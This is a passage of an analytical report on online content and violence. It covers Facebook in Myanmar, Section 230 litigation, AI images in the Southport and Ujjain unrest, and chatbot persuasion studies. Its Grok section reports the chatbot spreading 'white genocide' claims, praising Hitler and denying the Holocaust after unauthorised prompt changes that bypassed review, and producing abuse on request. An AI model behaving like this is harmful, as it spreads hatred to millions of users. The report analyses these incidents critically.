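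Both pathways could have operated at once and strengthened each other. In 2017 the army shared power with an elected civilian government, which had little reason to defend the Rohingya if most voters feared them. The army ran dozens of disguised pages, so it presumably thought public opinion was worth influencing. Soldiers also addressed civilians directly. *Myanmar's Rohingya People Called 'Muslim Dogs' Before Attacks, ICJ Hears* (Johnson, 2026) describes a Facebook video from August 2017 in which a soldier promised to "clear the villages where those animals live" and encouraged his audience to bring swords. That video was a serious harm on its own, so it is evidence about incitement by soldiers, but we can learn little from it about the effect of milder posts.

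Better moderation and a different ranking system might have reduced the number of civilians who joined in the violence or approved of it. They would have done less to stop the soldiers, for whom an arms embargo or a credible threat of prosecution was more relevant.

No one appears to have estimated what share of the violence was attributable to Facebook, and the method Yanagizawa-Drott used for Rwandan radio would not transfer easily. Many of the people whose support the army wanted lived outside Rakhine. If posts made the operation easier by turning opinion in Yangon, the largest city, against the Rohingya, Rakhine villages suffered the consequences whether or not anyone there had a phone. Comparing villages with and without a phone signal would then miss nearly all of the effect.

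Comparing the years before and after cheap SIM cards is also a weak way to measure Facebook's effect, because phones spread while Myanmar was ending censorship and holding its first competitive elections in decades, and while nationalist monks were organising against Muslims. Facebook probably contributed less to killings by soldiers than to civilian participation, but this is a guess based on soldiers being under orders while civilians could choose whether to take part.

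### Posts about everyone else

Schissler, who worked in Myanmar during the five years before the attacks, argues that most research on the case has looked at too narrow a range of content. It focuses on posts that describe the victims, such as claims that the Rohingya are foreign or are plotting to take over the country. Genocide also depends on the people expected to support it. Schissler uses a concept from genocide studies, in-group policing, in which members of the majority define what a loyal member should think and do.

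For example, users might call a Buddhist who defended the Rohingya a traitor. The post need not mention a Rohingya person, so a filter for hate speech against them would probably miss it. But if enough people who object to violence learn to keep quiet, everyone else will overestimate support for it. In a threshold model, that could be enough to bring in people who would otherwise have stayed at home. RTLM's listeners in Rwanda also learned to keep quiet, in a much more brutal way.

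Schissler also cites the researcher Prasse-Freeman's work on "hate bait", meaning posts that lead people to associate the Rohingya with hatred and danger without being hate speech themselves. Like in-group policing, hate bait is close to a pure case of small content harm, because a moderator could apply the rules perfectly to each post and still leave most of it online.

This argument affects what an attributable share for Myanmar would measure. It could be the share of violence that deleting every hateful post about the Rohingya would have prevented, or the share that removing Facebook from the country would have prevented. If in-group policing was important, removing Facebook would have prevented more violence. But it would also have silenced people who used Facebook to document abuses or argue against the nationalists.

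The evidence for in-group policing comes from Schissler's observations and a new reading of public material. It can show that people policed one another online, but not how many of them would have opposed the operation if they had felt free to speak. Schissler writes that hateful content warrants action whatever its causal effect, and does not think moderation has to wait for an answer.

### The genocide judgment

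Gambia, a mostly Muslim country in West Africa, brought a case against Myanmar in 2019 at the International Court of Justice, the UN court that settles disputes between states. On 19 November 2026 the judges ruled nine to six that Myanmar had committed genocide. ABC News' *In a landmark judgment, top UN court says Myanmar committed genocide* (2026) reports that this was the court's first ruling that a state had committed genocide.

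Genocide requires intent to destroy a group, at least in part. Governments rarely announce this intent, so the judges had to infer it from how Myanmar behaved. They could do so only if no other reasonable explanation fitted the evidence. Myanmar said it had been fighting terrorists. The six dissenting judges accepted that its forces had committed serious abuses, but thought Myanmar might have meant to expel the Rohingya or punish them collectively.

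Online hate speech was part of the evidence of intent. Gambia used the IIMM's work to argue that the army had deliberately produced and spread hatred on Facebook, according to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*. The International Court of Justice's *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2026) covers hate speech in two parts, one on the army and its commander, Min Aung Hlaing, and one on the "Facebook military network". It discusses hate speech again when explaining how the judges inferred intent.

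deHahn (2026), in *International Court of Justice's judgment on Myanmar's genocide of Rohingya people*, quotes the court's reasoning. Myanmar had "portrayed the Rohingya both as subhuman and as a violent threat", and this contributed to a climate in which people could target the group for destruction. Live Law's *Myanmar Committed Genocide Against Rohingyas* (2026) puts it more strongly, reporting that the court held that decades of discrimination and hate speech contributed to the genocidal acts. The wording that deHahn quotes is more cautious. To help prove intent, it was enough that hate speech formed part of a pattern. The judges did not have to work out how many deaths it caused.

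Incitement is a separate offence under the Genocide Convention and must be both direct and public. According to *The Rohingya genocide ruling, explained*, all but one of the 15 judges found that Myanmar had not incited private individuals in this way. Much of the hostile content that can add up to violence would not meet this test either, because it frightens or disgusts people without telling them to do anything. The court still found, by nine votes to six, that Myanmar had broken its duty to prevent genocide, because it did not restrain the civilians who joined the attacks.

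None of this decides whether Meta was responsible. Only states can be parties to a case at the ICJ, and the judgment's section on Facebook covers how the army used the platform. The day before the ruling, the civil society group Myanmar Internet Project asked people to keep paying attention to the companies. Its *Ahead of the ICJ Judgement* (2026) called for better moderation in Myanmar's minority languages and firmer action against repeat offenders, whatever the court decided.

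### The killing of Meareg Amare

Ethiopia's government went to war with forces from the northern region of Tigray in November 2020. Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan, was a chemistry professor in Bahir Dar, a city in the neighbouring Amhara region. In autumn 2021, Facebook users posted his photograph and home address and called for his murder. Attackers then shot him at close range, and he died outside the family home.

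His son, Abrham Meareg, says that he repeatedly asked Facebook to remove the posts and that the company did nothing. He and Foxglove, a British nonprofit that supports his case, also say that Facebook's algorithm promoted the posts for weeks, according to the news article *What could Meta's US settlement mean around the world* (2026). In 2022 he sued Meta in Kenya, where many of Facebook's moderators for the region worked. In the suit, he blames the algorithm and Facebook's limited moderation in east Africa.

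The posts about Meareg Amare published his address next to a demand for his death. Anyone who could read them would have seen the danger, so they were not small content harms. If his son is right, ordinary moderation failed. The case is still relevant to the aggregate pathway because a company with too few moderators to catch posts like these will hardly notice a gradual increase in milder hostility. Other posts may also have made his neighbours more willing to tolerate an attack on a Tigrayan, but the evidence about his death does not show whether they did.

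Meta fought for years to keep the suit out of court. Kenya's High Court has ruled that it can go ahead, but as of late August 2026 no court had considered its merits. Section 230, the American law that defeated the Rohingya suit, does not bind Kenyan courts, so Kenyan judges could be among the first to examine evidence about what Facebook's algorithm did during a conflict.

### How Section 230 ended the Rohingya suit

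The Rohingya suit began in 2021, when a refugee who had fled Myanmar after the army detained her father in 2012 sued Meta for product liability and negligence. A second woman joined later. MediaPost's *Court Won't Revive Lawsuit Against Meta Over Rohingya Genocide* dates the suit to about three years after the assessment Facebook commissioned. The plaintiffs wanted to represent a class of Rohingya and sought at least $150 billion.

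A district court in California dismissed the suit because the plaintiffs had waited too long to sue. On 28 April 2026 the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal for a different reason, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996. Section 230 blocks a claim if the defendant runs an interactive computer service, the claim treats the defendant as the publisher or speaker of information, and someone else provided that information. Nobody disputed that Facebook was an interactive computer service.

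The plaintiffs argued that their complaint was about a badly designed product, not publishing. They said that likes and shares rewarded people for extreme posts, that the algorithm amplified those posts, and that users could not report them in Burmese. The court had accepted a design claim before, in a case about a Snapchat filter that showed how fast a user was travelling and allegedly encouraged speeding. But the danger of the filter did not depend on what other users had written, whereas the violence against the Rohingya allegedly came from what people read in the posts. The court's earlier decisions had also classed recommending content as publishing, even when users had not asked for that content.

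The argument about reporting in Burmese might have done better, because in 2025 the same court had allowed some claims about a website's reporting tools to go ahead despite Section 230. But the plaintiffs mentioned it only once in their opening brief and did not defend it in their reply, so the judges ruled that they had forfeited it.

They then decided that Meta had not helped to create the posts, because it had only given users empty boxes to write in and promoted whatever attracted engagement. The plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that the algorithm treated anti-Rohingya posts differently from any others.

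The court's reasoning makes it very hard to sue over harm that builds up from many posts. The plaintiffs mainly argued that an algorithm with no preference for hatred will still spread it, because people react to it. The court counted the lack of a preference in Meta's favour. The plaintiffs also traced the harm to Meta's decision about how to rank millions of posts, but the court traced it to the individual posts, each with its own author.

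The plaintiffs also tried to avoid Section 230 by arguing that Myanmar's law should apply. But their own expert could not find any case in Myanmar about a social media company, and the judges concluded that Myanmar's laws did not sufficiently establish its interest in protecting people from harmful posts. People in countries with little internet regulation are likely to face the same problem if they sue in the United States.

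All three judges nevertheless thought that their court's earlier decisions had stretched Section 230 too far. Marsha Berzon, joined by William Fletcher, wrote that she would have let the claims proceed if those decisions had not bound her. In her view, a recommendation is a message from the company itself. She cited *Anderson v. TikTok*, a 2024 case about a ten-year-old girl who died trying a choking game after TikTok recommended videos of it to her. Another appeals court refused to apply Section 230 in that case, relying on a recent Supreme Court decision that platforms make "expressive choices" when they decide how to arrange other people's posts.

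Ryan Nelson, the third judge, agreed that algorithms had received too much protection but thought the Rohingya suit was the wrong case for correcting this. He described the 2009 algorithm as primitive and not tailored to individual users. Berzon replied that the complaint did allege personal recommendations, and that it made no difference whether they were personal. Nelson also doubted that Facebook counts as a product, since product liability traditionally covers physical goods. Winning on Section 230 could also create a new problem for plaintiffs, because if a recommendation is the company's own speech, the company can argue that the First Amendment protects it.

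Some specialists in internet law think the judges should have left their precedents alone. In *Ninth Circuit Panel Goes Out of Its Way to Question Section 230*, Eric Goldman calls the attacks on the Rohingya a terrible tragedy but thinks the facts clearly support immunity. Cope (2026), writing for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, criticises a later ruling in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Will Force Online Platforms That Host User Speech*. In that ruling, the Ninth Circuit held that Meta could not immediately appeal when a lower court denied it immunity. Cope argues more generally that without early dismissal, services of all sizes face long and expensive lawsuits over what their users write. A small site might then delete anything controversial, including posts by people trying to report atrocities.

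The two Rohingya women asked the full Ninth Circuit to rehear their case. Curley (2026) reported in June, in *Meta Says 9th Circ. Needn't Revisit Facebook Genocide Ruling*, that Meta opposed the petition, and no decision appears to have been reported since. Even if the women won the rehearing, a court would still have to decide whether they sued too late, which the appeals judges did not address.

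Claims about a product's design can succeed when the harm depends less on what other people post. In August 2026 Meta agreed to pay $18 billion to settle a lawsuit by 29 US states, which said that it had designed addictive products that hooked young people. An endless feed can keep a child awake even if every video is harmless, whereas the harm to the Rohingya depended on what the posts said.

### One victim and ten thousand

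If the Rohingya plaintiffs got past Section 230, they would still have to prove that Facebook caused their losses. No court has examined whether it did. The Ninth Circuit took their allegations as true only to decide whether the case could continue.

In an ordinary civil case, a plaintiff has to show that the defendant more likely than not caused the harm. For toxic chemicals, American courts often ask for evidence that exposure more than doubled the risk of a disease, because more than half of the cases among exposed people would then be due to the exposure. Suppose Facebook caused 1,000 of 10,000 deaths in Rakhine. If nothing distinguished those deaths from the rest, each family could show only a one in ten chance that Facebook caused their relative's death, and all 10,000 claims could fail.

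Courts have sometimes relaxed this requirement. In 1997 California's Supreme Court held that people who had developed cancer after breathing asbestos from many manufacturers' products did not have to prove whose fibres had started the tumour. They only had to show that a company's product had been a substantial factor in adding to the total dose, and so to the risk. Similarly, no one can say which hostile posts persuaded a particular attacker. But unlike the asbestos cancers, the killings of Rohingya happened because soldiers and their commanders chose to commit a crime. A court could well treat those choices as breaking the chain of causation between the company and the deaths.

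The US Supreme Court unanimously rejected a comparable claim in *Twitter v. Taamneh* (2023). The family of a man killed in an Islamic State attack on an Istanbul nightclub had sued Twitter, Facebook and Google for aiding and abetting it. The companies' algorithms had handled the group's posts like any others, and the family could not show a close enough connection between the companies and that particular attack. The ruling applied an anti-terrorism law, so it does not settle whether a claim about negligent design would succeed. But when many small harms add up to violence, their connection to a particular attack is rarely close.

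Abrham Meareg has a much simpler case to prove. There is one victim, his father, whose name and address were in the posts, and Abrham says he warned Facebook about them in time. He may still have to show that the gunmen had seen the posts, or had learned about his father from somebody who had.

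## Southport, 2024, and Ujjain, 2026: AI-made images in unrest

In all the cases described so far, people wrote, filmed or edited the hostile content. Generative AI, software that produces text, images or video on request, could make such content cheaper and more convincing. Officials or expert witnesses have said that AI contributed to the British riots of summer 2024 and to a clash over a mosque in the Indian city of Ujjain in September 2026. The evidence is mostly parliamentary testimony, police statements and news reports, which can't be used to isolate the effect of AI the way hills made it possible to isolate the effect of radio in Rwanda.

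AI's effect also depends heavily on what people would have used instead. In India in 2018, old photographs from Syria and an edited clip from Pakistan were enough to frighten whole districts. Suppose a fake video made with AI brings 100 people to a riot, and an old clip with a false caption would have brought 90. AI then accounts for only 10 of the 100 people brought by the lie. To make a difference, AI has to add something the old clip lacked, such as speed, volume, local detail or credibility.

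### A false name

On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old killed three girls at a Taylor Swift-themed dance class in Southport, a town in north-west England. Within hours, social media users claimed that the killer was a Muslim asylum seeker called "Ali Al-Shakati". The name was false, and the attacker was born in Cardiff. Police said the next day that the name was wrong, but British law limits what they can publish about suspects under 18 and about cases heading for trial.

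X displayed false or unfounded claims about the attacker 155 million times between 29 July and 9 August, according to *Social media, misinformation and harmful algorithms* (2025), the report of an inquiry that the House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee launched after the riots. The false name also appeared in X's "Trending in the UK" list and among TikTok's suggested searches, so the platforms were showing it to people who had not looked for it.

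The same report's "potential reach" figure of 1.7 billion people, about 25 times the population of the UK, is close to meaningless. It is the sum of the followers of the accounts and pages where the name appeared, so it includes many people more than once and many others who never saw the name.

Violence spread from Southport to many other towns and cities. Euronews (2025) reported that rioters attacked mosques, libraries, community centres and housing for asylum seekers. Police made more than 800 arrests in the first few weeks, according to *Terms of reference for a rapid review* (2024) by HMICFRS, the police inspectorate for England and Wales.

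### Local rioters

Those terms of reference mention far-right groups that used social media to spread false information and mobilise demonstrators. But HMICFRS's later summary, *Police ill-equipped to tackle impact of online content during serious disorder* (May 2025), reported no conclusive evidence that any specific group or network had planned and coordinated the disorder. Inspectors found that disaffected individuals, influencers and groups had done most of the inciting, and that most participants lived locally. They described the causes as complex, but said the speed and volume of online content "further fuelled" the spread of the disorder.

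The MPs found that people had used closed groups on Telegram and WhatsApp to coordinate and incite violence. This is compatible with the inspectorate's view, because a group in each town can plan its own protest without a national network.

Since most rioters were local, the unrest probably did not spread through people travelling from town to town, as militias did in Rwanda. It more likely spread through news and online content. Each town may have reacted separately to the killings and the false claims (a common cause), or to riots elsewhere (a cascade). The police denied the false name on 30 July, but the disorder continued into August, so belief in that name is unlikely to explain the later riots on its own.

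Accounts differ on how much of the violence to blame on the internet. The House of Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee concluded that online activity had "played a key part" in driving it. The Free Speech Union, which campaigns against restrictions on speech, points to a passage in the inspectorate's full report that cites the Children's Commissioner. Her conversations with people arrested did not support blaming online misinformation, racism or right-wing influences. The inspectorate's report also mentions long-standing deprivation and lost trust in the police. The Commissioner's conversations deserve some weight but, like Straus's interviews in Rwandan prisons, they can miss cases where content influenced the friends who brought someone along.

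The Joint Council for the Welfare of Immigrants, a charity with no obvious reason to defend X, also warned the MPs against blaming social media alone. Its witness asked whether anyone would have blamed pigeons if they had carried the message. The comparison is a little generous to X, which picks out the messages that people find most engaging.

### The giant in the Union Jack T-shirt

Several submissions to the MPs argued that AI-generated content had strengthened misinformation and hateful messages during the riots. The clearest examples are two images on Meta's platforms. One shows a giant man in a Union Jack T-shirt chasing Muslim men, and the other shows Muslim men chasing a blonde toddler in a Union Jack T-shirt. Meta decided at the time that neither broke its rules on hate speech or incitement. Its Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews such decisions, said both images were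 likely AI-generated and overruled the company in April 2025, almost nine months after the riots began.

Nobody would mistake the giant for a news photograph. These images are closer to propaganda posters than to fake evidence, and before AI someone would have had to draw them. The MPs recommended visible labels on all AI-generated content, but a label would have made little difference to a picture that few people took for a real event. (In May 2026 the government was still resisting the committee's calls for reform, according to Lewis Silkin's *Online safety, generative AI and misinformation* (2026), an update from a law firm.)

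Easily made AI posters could still matter if they added greatly to the volume of hostile content. The committee's figures on reach do not separate AI images from other posts, so they don't show whether this happened. But ordinary posts were already spreading with very little resistance. A campaign group looked at 1,060 posts from five prominent accounts that published harmful or misleading content, and only about one displayed a Community Note, X's system for letting users add corrections. One of the posts read "An illegal migrant arrived on a boat one month ago", which anyone could have written without AI. TikTok told the MPs that most of the protest material on its site was documentary or bystander footage.

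AI may have contributed more through text than through images. Channel3Now, a website that presented itself as a news outlet, published the false name alongside genuine police statements. Stephanie Lamy, a disinformation analyst, thought this mixture meant the site was probably using generative AI to gather material from news and social media, which would have made it vulnerable to bad data. If she is right, software may have given a rumour the credibility of a news report without anyone deciding to lie. However, a careless editor could have produced the same page by hand, and the inquiry also received evidence comparing the site to Russian operations that disguise a story's source.

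The false name appeared within hours and was specific enough to sound like inside knowledge. AI could add little to a lie that already had much of the speed and credibility AI is supposed to supply. The inquiry's evidence gives little reason to think that the riots would have been much smaller without AI images.

The MPs were more worried about the next crisis. They heard that someone could build a system to tailor false stories to particular audiences for as little as $400, and that a very basic script could write 1,000 versions of one false message and learn from how people respond. Readers might mistake those versions for the views of many people who agree independently, much as the Myanmar army's pages looked like separate sources. But the messages would still have to reach people. Marianna Spring, the BBC's disinformation correspondent, told the MPs that deepfakes (realistic AI-made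 fakes) had been effective only because algorithms recommended them to a wide audience.

AI tools, especially for video, have also improved a lot since the 2024 riots, so their apparently small part in those riots is a poor guide to what they could do now. The Ujjain case is more recent and involves video.

### A mosque in the way of a road

Ujjain, a Hindu holy city in the central Indian state of Madhya Pradesh, will host a huge festival, the Simhastha, in 2028. To prepare for the crowds, the city is widening a road beside a mosque, the Shahi Masjid. The mosque dates from 1390, according to *Protests against demolition of Ujjain’s Shahi Masjid intensify* (2026). The roadworks affect more than 80 religious and commercial structures, the Hindi newspaper Nai Dunia reported in 2026.

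Official descriptions of what the mosque would lose varied a lot. The district administration spoke of a piece about 9 feet long and 4 feet wide, according to *Ujjain Tense After Mosque Demolition Drive* (Mehta, 2026). But *Ujjain Shahi Masjid Row* (Sam, 2026) describes a court order of 9 September, according to which the plan involved portions of the prayer hall and a minaret. Someone who had followed the court case could reasonably have feared a much bigger loss than 36 square feet.

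That order dismissed two petitions arguing that the work violated the petitioners' constitutional rights, including those to religious freedom and property. The judge found that the city had followed the proper procedure and was not discriminating, and noted that it had already removed parts of ten temples and one mosque on the same road.

The trustees appealed, but the court hearing set for Friday 25 September did not take place. According to *Protests against demolition of Ujjain’s Shahi Masjid intensify*, the authorities began demolition the next day, and a large crowd came out to protest. The protesters had a real grievance before anyone blamed a fake video. The city wanted part of a mosque more than 600 years old, and it had reportedly started work while the trustees' appeal was pending.

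Free Press Journal's *MP’s Ujjain Shahi Masjid Removal Sees Stone-Pelting, Tear Gas* (2026) gives an hour-by-hour account of what followed. On Sunday evening thousands of people gathered peacefully around the mosque and formed a human chain so that a Hindu procession could pass. Around midnight the city brought in excavators and dumper trucks. At about 4 am officials and Muslim representatives agreed that the community would remove the affected portion itself, and work began at around 8.30.

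An hour later, women from nearby lanes began protesting and people threw stones at the security forces. At about 10.30, people in mosque WhatsApp groups asked others to come. By noon a large crowd had formed, and people threw more stones. Police used tear gas and beat people back with canes. The court noted the settlement and disposed of the appeal the same day.

Police said six officers were hurt. Officers probably hurt some protesters too, given how they cleared the streets. The number of people facing charges grew quickly. Outlook India's *Ujjain Police Begin Crackdown On Social Media Creators After Shahi Masjid Clashes* (2026) put it at seven on Monday evening, with 15 people detained, while Mehta reported ten, including five social media influencers. Nai Dunia's *उज्जैन में अफवाहों से फैला उपद्रव* (2026) reported eight cases against more than 30 people by Tuesday, plus charges against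 four young men over online rumours and AI content.

The clash was between protesters and police rather than between Hindus and Muslims, so it was not strictly communal violence. It was also far from a tail event.

### What the police blamed

Police said that AI-made pictures and videos had inflamed the crowd. According to Jagran (2026), another Hindi newspaper, police said that posts had falsely claimed the authorities were pulling down the whole mosque. Some posts compared this with the destruction of the Babri Masjid, a mosque in Ayodhya that a Hindu mob tore down in 1992. In *How AI Was Misused To Create Communal Clashes*, Kumar (2026) adds that the fake images showed the entire building being demolished, and attributes the whole clash to a fake video.

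Kumar repeats the police account as fact, but the police were a party to the dispute. By most accounts they had more than 2,000 officers in the area, and they still lost control of the streets for a while. A fake video is a convenient explanation for that because it makes the crowd look deceived rather than angry about a real demolition. The New Indian Express' *Madhya Pradesh* (2026) reports that the police chief also blamed people from outside the district.

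The posts that police described in most detail were plain calls to gather. One man asked people on Instagram on 27 September to come to the square near the mosque, and another asked them to come to the mosque at 2 am. On Monday morning a third man said in a video that police had arrived with an excavator and that everyone should hurry there. These posts needed no AI, and the excavators really were nearby. Nai Dunia reports that two other accounts posted AI-made content, but gives no upload times or viewing figures for it.

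Thousands of people had gathered before the Monday morning posts. If the AI clips appeared after 9.30, they might have enlarged the crowd at noon but could not have started the stone-throwing.

Some protesters may also have understood the settlement and rejected it. The state leader of AIMIM, a party whose support is mainly Muslim, accused unnamed people of trading away the mosque to protect their own business. He objected to the deal itself, so a correction that most of the mosque was safe would not have answered his complaint.

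Still, the police claim is plausible. The city's qazi, a senior Muslim cleric, had released a video accepting the road-widening and asking people to stay at home. Footage of the whole mosque coming down would have undermined that message, especially among people too far away to see the building themselves.

### A real excavator with a false caption

Local detail is probably the main thing AI could have added in Ujjain. Old footage of another demolition would have shown the wrong mosque, and many residents would have noticed. The Shahi Masjid had not collapsed, so there was no real footage of it collapsing. An AI clip could show people exactly what they feared, within minutes of a rumour starting.

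But anyone near the mosque could have made a similar video without AI, just as quickly, by filming a real excavator and adding a caption saying that the city was about to destroy the whole building. That video would have shown the right streets and mosque, and it would have been harder to debunk because only the caption was false. AI would then have made a difference only to people who wouldn't go out unless they saw the building fall. There may have been some, but the weekend's crowds suggest that many people didn't need to see that.

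The evidence that AI content caused either outbreak is weak. The British riots would very probably have happened without it. In Ujjain, some confrontation was likely once the demolition went ahead, although AI clips could have brought more people into it. A larger effect can't be ruled out, because some people join a crowd only once enough others have, and one clip might have brought out the few they were waiting for. But the same is true of every plain call to gather.

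The Ujjain police could make their case much stronger by releasing the clips with their upload times and view counts, and by establishing which detainees had seen the clips before going out.

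## Grok, 2025: when one change alters millions of chatbot answers

In Southport and Ujjain, people used AI to make pictures or videos and then chose to post them. But in 2025, Grok, a chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, produced hostile content in answers to people who had asked about something else. Users of X, Musk's social network, can tag Grok under any post to get a public answer in the thread, or talk to it privately. About 117 million people use Grok's features each month, according to *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*.

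### Two bad instructions

On 14 May 2025 somebody changed Grok's system prompt, the standing instructions a chatbot receives with each user's message. Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reproduces xAI's statement that the change, made at about 3.15 am Pacific time, directed Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". The topic was "white genocide", the false claim that white South Africans are the victims of an organised campaign of extermination. Grok began raising it in reply to questions about a baseball player's salary and how many times HBO had changed its name.

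Some of these replies were fairly mild. Gizmodo's *Grok AI Is Replying to Random Tweets With Information About White Genocide* includes one posted under a photo of a puppy. The reply called the claim of white genocide "highly contested", gave a figure for farm murders, and added that courts and official data contradicted it. A moderator who saw only this reply would probably have taken it for a harmless glitch.

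xAI reversed the change but did not say exactly when. 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About ‘White Genocide’?* (2025) says the replies went on for a few hours. In Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025), the company admits that somebody had got round its review process. It promised stricter checks on prompt changes, a team to monitor Grok's answers around the clock, and publication of its prompts. xAI had already blamed a rogue employee once that year, after Grok briefly suppressed sources that accused Musk and Donald Trump of spreading misinformation.

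The second episode came less than two months later. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI's account of it. At about 11 pm Pacific time on 7 July, an update restored some old instructions, including that Grok was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct" and that it should reflect the tone of the post it was answering. Grok praised Hitler, posted antisemitic replies and called itself "MechaHitler". The update was live for 16 hours before xAI disabled the account on X, although people could still use Grok privately, as KION reported. xAI then removed the old code, reworked the system and published the new prompt.

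The safeguards from May did not prevent this. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out that the line about political correctness was missing from xAI's published prompt history, so nobody outside the company could have objected to it in advance.

The two faults also worked differently. In May, Grok raised one subject everywhere. In July, it copied whatever thread it was in, and xAI found that it reinforced users' existing leanings, "including any hate speech in the same X thread". This diagnosis comes from xAI, which has an obvious interest in blaming a rogue employee or forgotten code.

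At least two later episodes followed. In November 2025 Grok claimed in a French reply that the gas chambers at Auschwitz were designed for disinfection. *French authorities probe Grok 'Holocaust-denying comments'* reports that the reply was still online two days later, when Paris prosecutors added it to an investigation of X. In March 2026 Grok produced profane abuse of Islam and Hinduism after users asked for "vulgar" comments, Harris (2026) reported for Sky News in *Grok posts about fatal football disasters 'sickening', says government*. The failure in that case was that Grok complied with a request for offensive content.

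### How many people saw the replies

Nobody has published total views for either 2025 episode. In an article listed in the AI Incident Database, Ars Technica counted "dozens if not hundreds" of the May replies after X had deleted many.

The audience for a typical reply is small. In *Asking Grok*, Bobek, Demirel and Pröllochs (2026) collected a random sample of 169,137 requests and replies from 7 March to 28 May 2025, which includes the May episode. The median reply had 44 views and no likes or reposts. At that rate, 500 replies about white genocide would have had 22,000 views in total, compared with 155 million for the false claims about the Southport attacker. The true figure was probably higher, because a few replies get far more views than the median. The Holocaust-denying reply in French reportedly had a million views, though that count may be for the post it was answering.

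A larger dataset shows how easily an audit can miss an episode like this. *@GrokSet* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) covers 1.1 million tweets from threads involving Grok between March and October 2025. An automated filter flagged only 366 of Grok's replies, or 0.09 per cent, and classed none of them as a threat or an attack on someone's identity. Yet the period includes 8 July, when Grok was praising Hitler. Migliarini and colleagues warn that X may have deleted the worst replies before they could collect them. But even with nothing deleted, 16 hours is only about 0.3 per cent of seven months, so a sample spread evenly over the period would have looked about 99.7 per cent clean even if every reply in those hours had been hateful.

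### Errors that cancel and errors that add up

Suppose a million people each answer a neighbour's question about a minority, and each answer is independently and equally likely to make the neighbour one unit more or one unit less hostile. The changes mostly cancel. Their total is typically about 1,000 units, the square root of a million, so the average change per neighbour is only about a thousandth of a unit.

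If one chatbot instead gives all million answers and makes the same error each time, the errors don't cancel. They add up to a million units, a thousand times the earlier total, although no single answer is worse than before.

The answers don't have to be identical for this to matter. If the correlation between any two errors is ρ, the typical size of the total for n answers is

√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

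With a million answers and a correlation of only 0.01, this is about 100,000 units, a hundred times the figure for independent errors.

Independent errors still do harm when they cancel out on average, because half a million people still became more hostile. In the earlier hypothetical population, making everyone more hostile by a tenth of a standard deviation raised the number of people ready to attack from 3,200 to 4,800. If a random half became more hostile by that amount and the other half less hostile, the number would rise to about 3,400. The independent errors would add roughly a sixth as many potential attackers as the shared error.

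The comparison also somewhat overstates the difference between chatbots and people, because human prejudices are far from independent. Neighbours share newspapers, politicians and old grudges, and RTLM broadcast the same message to all its listeners at once. But a change to a chatbot can alter its answers overnight, including in places with no history of hostility to the group concerned.

An error is also easier to fix when it has a single source. xAI stopped the July fault within a day, whereas the edited Karachi video was still getting people killed in India a year after a fact-checker had exposed it. But people noticed the Grok faults quickly because the replies were bizarre. A slight bias in answers to ordinary questions about immigrants could last for months before anyone noticed.

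The July fault would have pushed users in different directions. A chatbot that copies its users makes hostile people more hostile and may make tolerant people more tolerant, which widens the spread of attitudes without moving the average. In the same hypothetical population, widening the spread by one-tenth raised the number of people ready to attack to almost 14,000. A chatbot that agrees with everybody could therefore be more dangerous than one with a small, fixed prejudice. This comparison is only a calculation, and nobody has measured either effect for Grok.

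### Bias without a faulty update

Chatbots can also treat groups differently when they are working as intended. The usual test is to change only the group in a question and compare the answers. *MIRAGE* (2026), an audit of anti-Muslim bias in leading models, includes a template in which the model continues a conversation about a new neighbour. In one version the neighbour is a Muslim called Fatima, and in others the name and religion change. A consistent difference between the answers is evidence of bias, even if each answer looks acceptable alone.

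Different companies' models can share a weakness, so errors can be correlated across the whole industry even if no single company makes a bad change. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American group that campaigns against antisemitism, found that the most widely used chatbots all recognised and rejected antisemitism less effectively in Persian than in English, according to The Jerusalem Post's *ADL*. A Persian speaker could not avoid this problem by switching between them.

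Neither kind of test measures what the answers do to the people who read them.

### From an opinion to a petition

There is good evidence that a chatbot can change people's opinions when instructed to. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, using 19 models and 707 political issues. The researchers instructed each model to argue for a particular position, in conversations averaging nine minutes. Compared with a control group, the leading models moved people's opinions by about 9 to 12 points on a 100-point scale. A month after talking to one of them, GPT-4o, participants still showed 36 to 42 per cent of the original effect.

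A conversation was 41 to 52 per cent more persuasive than a 200-word message, which implies that the message alone shifted people's views by about 7 points. Most people who see a Grok reply on X read it without conversing with Grok. The May replies were also shorter, often balanced and usually irrelevant to the thread, so they probably changed few minds.

The most persuasive instruction was to give people plenty of information. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than a point. The methods that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate. Two versions of GPT-4o that differed only in their later training were more than 3 points apart in persuasiveness, so an update can change how persuasive a chatbot is to all its users at once.

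Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions*, tested whether chatbots can get people to act, not just change their opinions, in two studies of 14,779 British adults in total. Chatbots tried to persuade them to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare, which meant entering their name and email address on a separate website. The share who signed was 12.8 percentage points higher than in the control group in the first study and 19.7 points higher in the second.

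The arguments that changed the most minds did not produce the most signatures. The correlation between the two effects was 0.05 across the 15 versions of the chatbot in the first study and 0.18 across the eight strategies in the second, and neither is distinguishable from zero. Opinions changed mainly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mainly from people who already supported it.

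This result is relevant to violence because the people most likely to attack a minority already dislike it. If a chatbot mobilised them without changing anyone's views, an opinion poll would miss the effect.

But signing a petition is legal and takes a minute. The chatbots were much less effective at getting people to do a tedious task. When participants could raise money for the cause by clicking up to 100 times, the conversation added 2.3 clicks, and the effect was no longer statistically significant when the researchers left out one of the eight petitions. These results are weak evidence that a chatbot could get many people to risk prison. The participants were also paid to talk to the chatbot, and it may be hard to get people to listen for seven minutes outside a study.

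### Chatbots that reduce hostility

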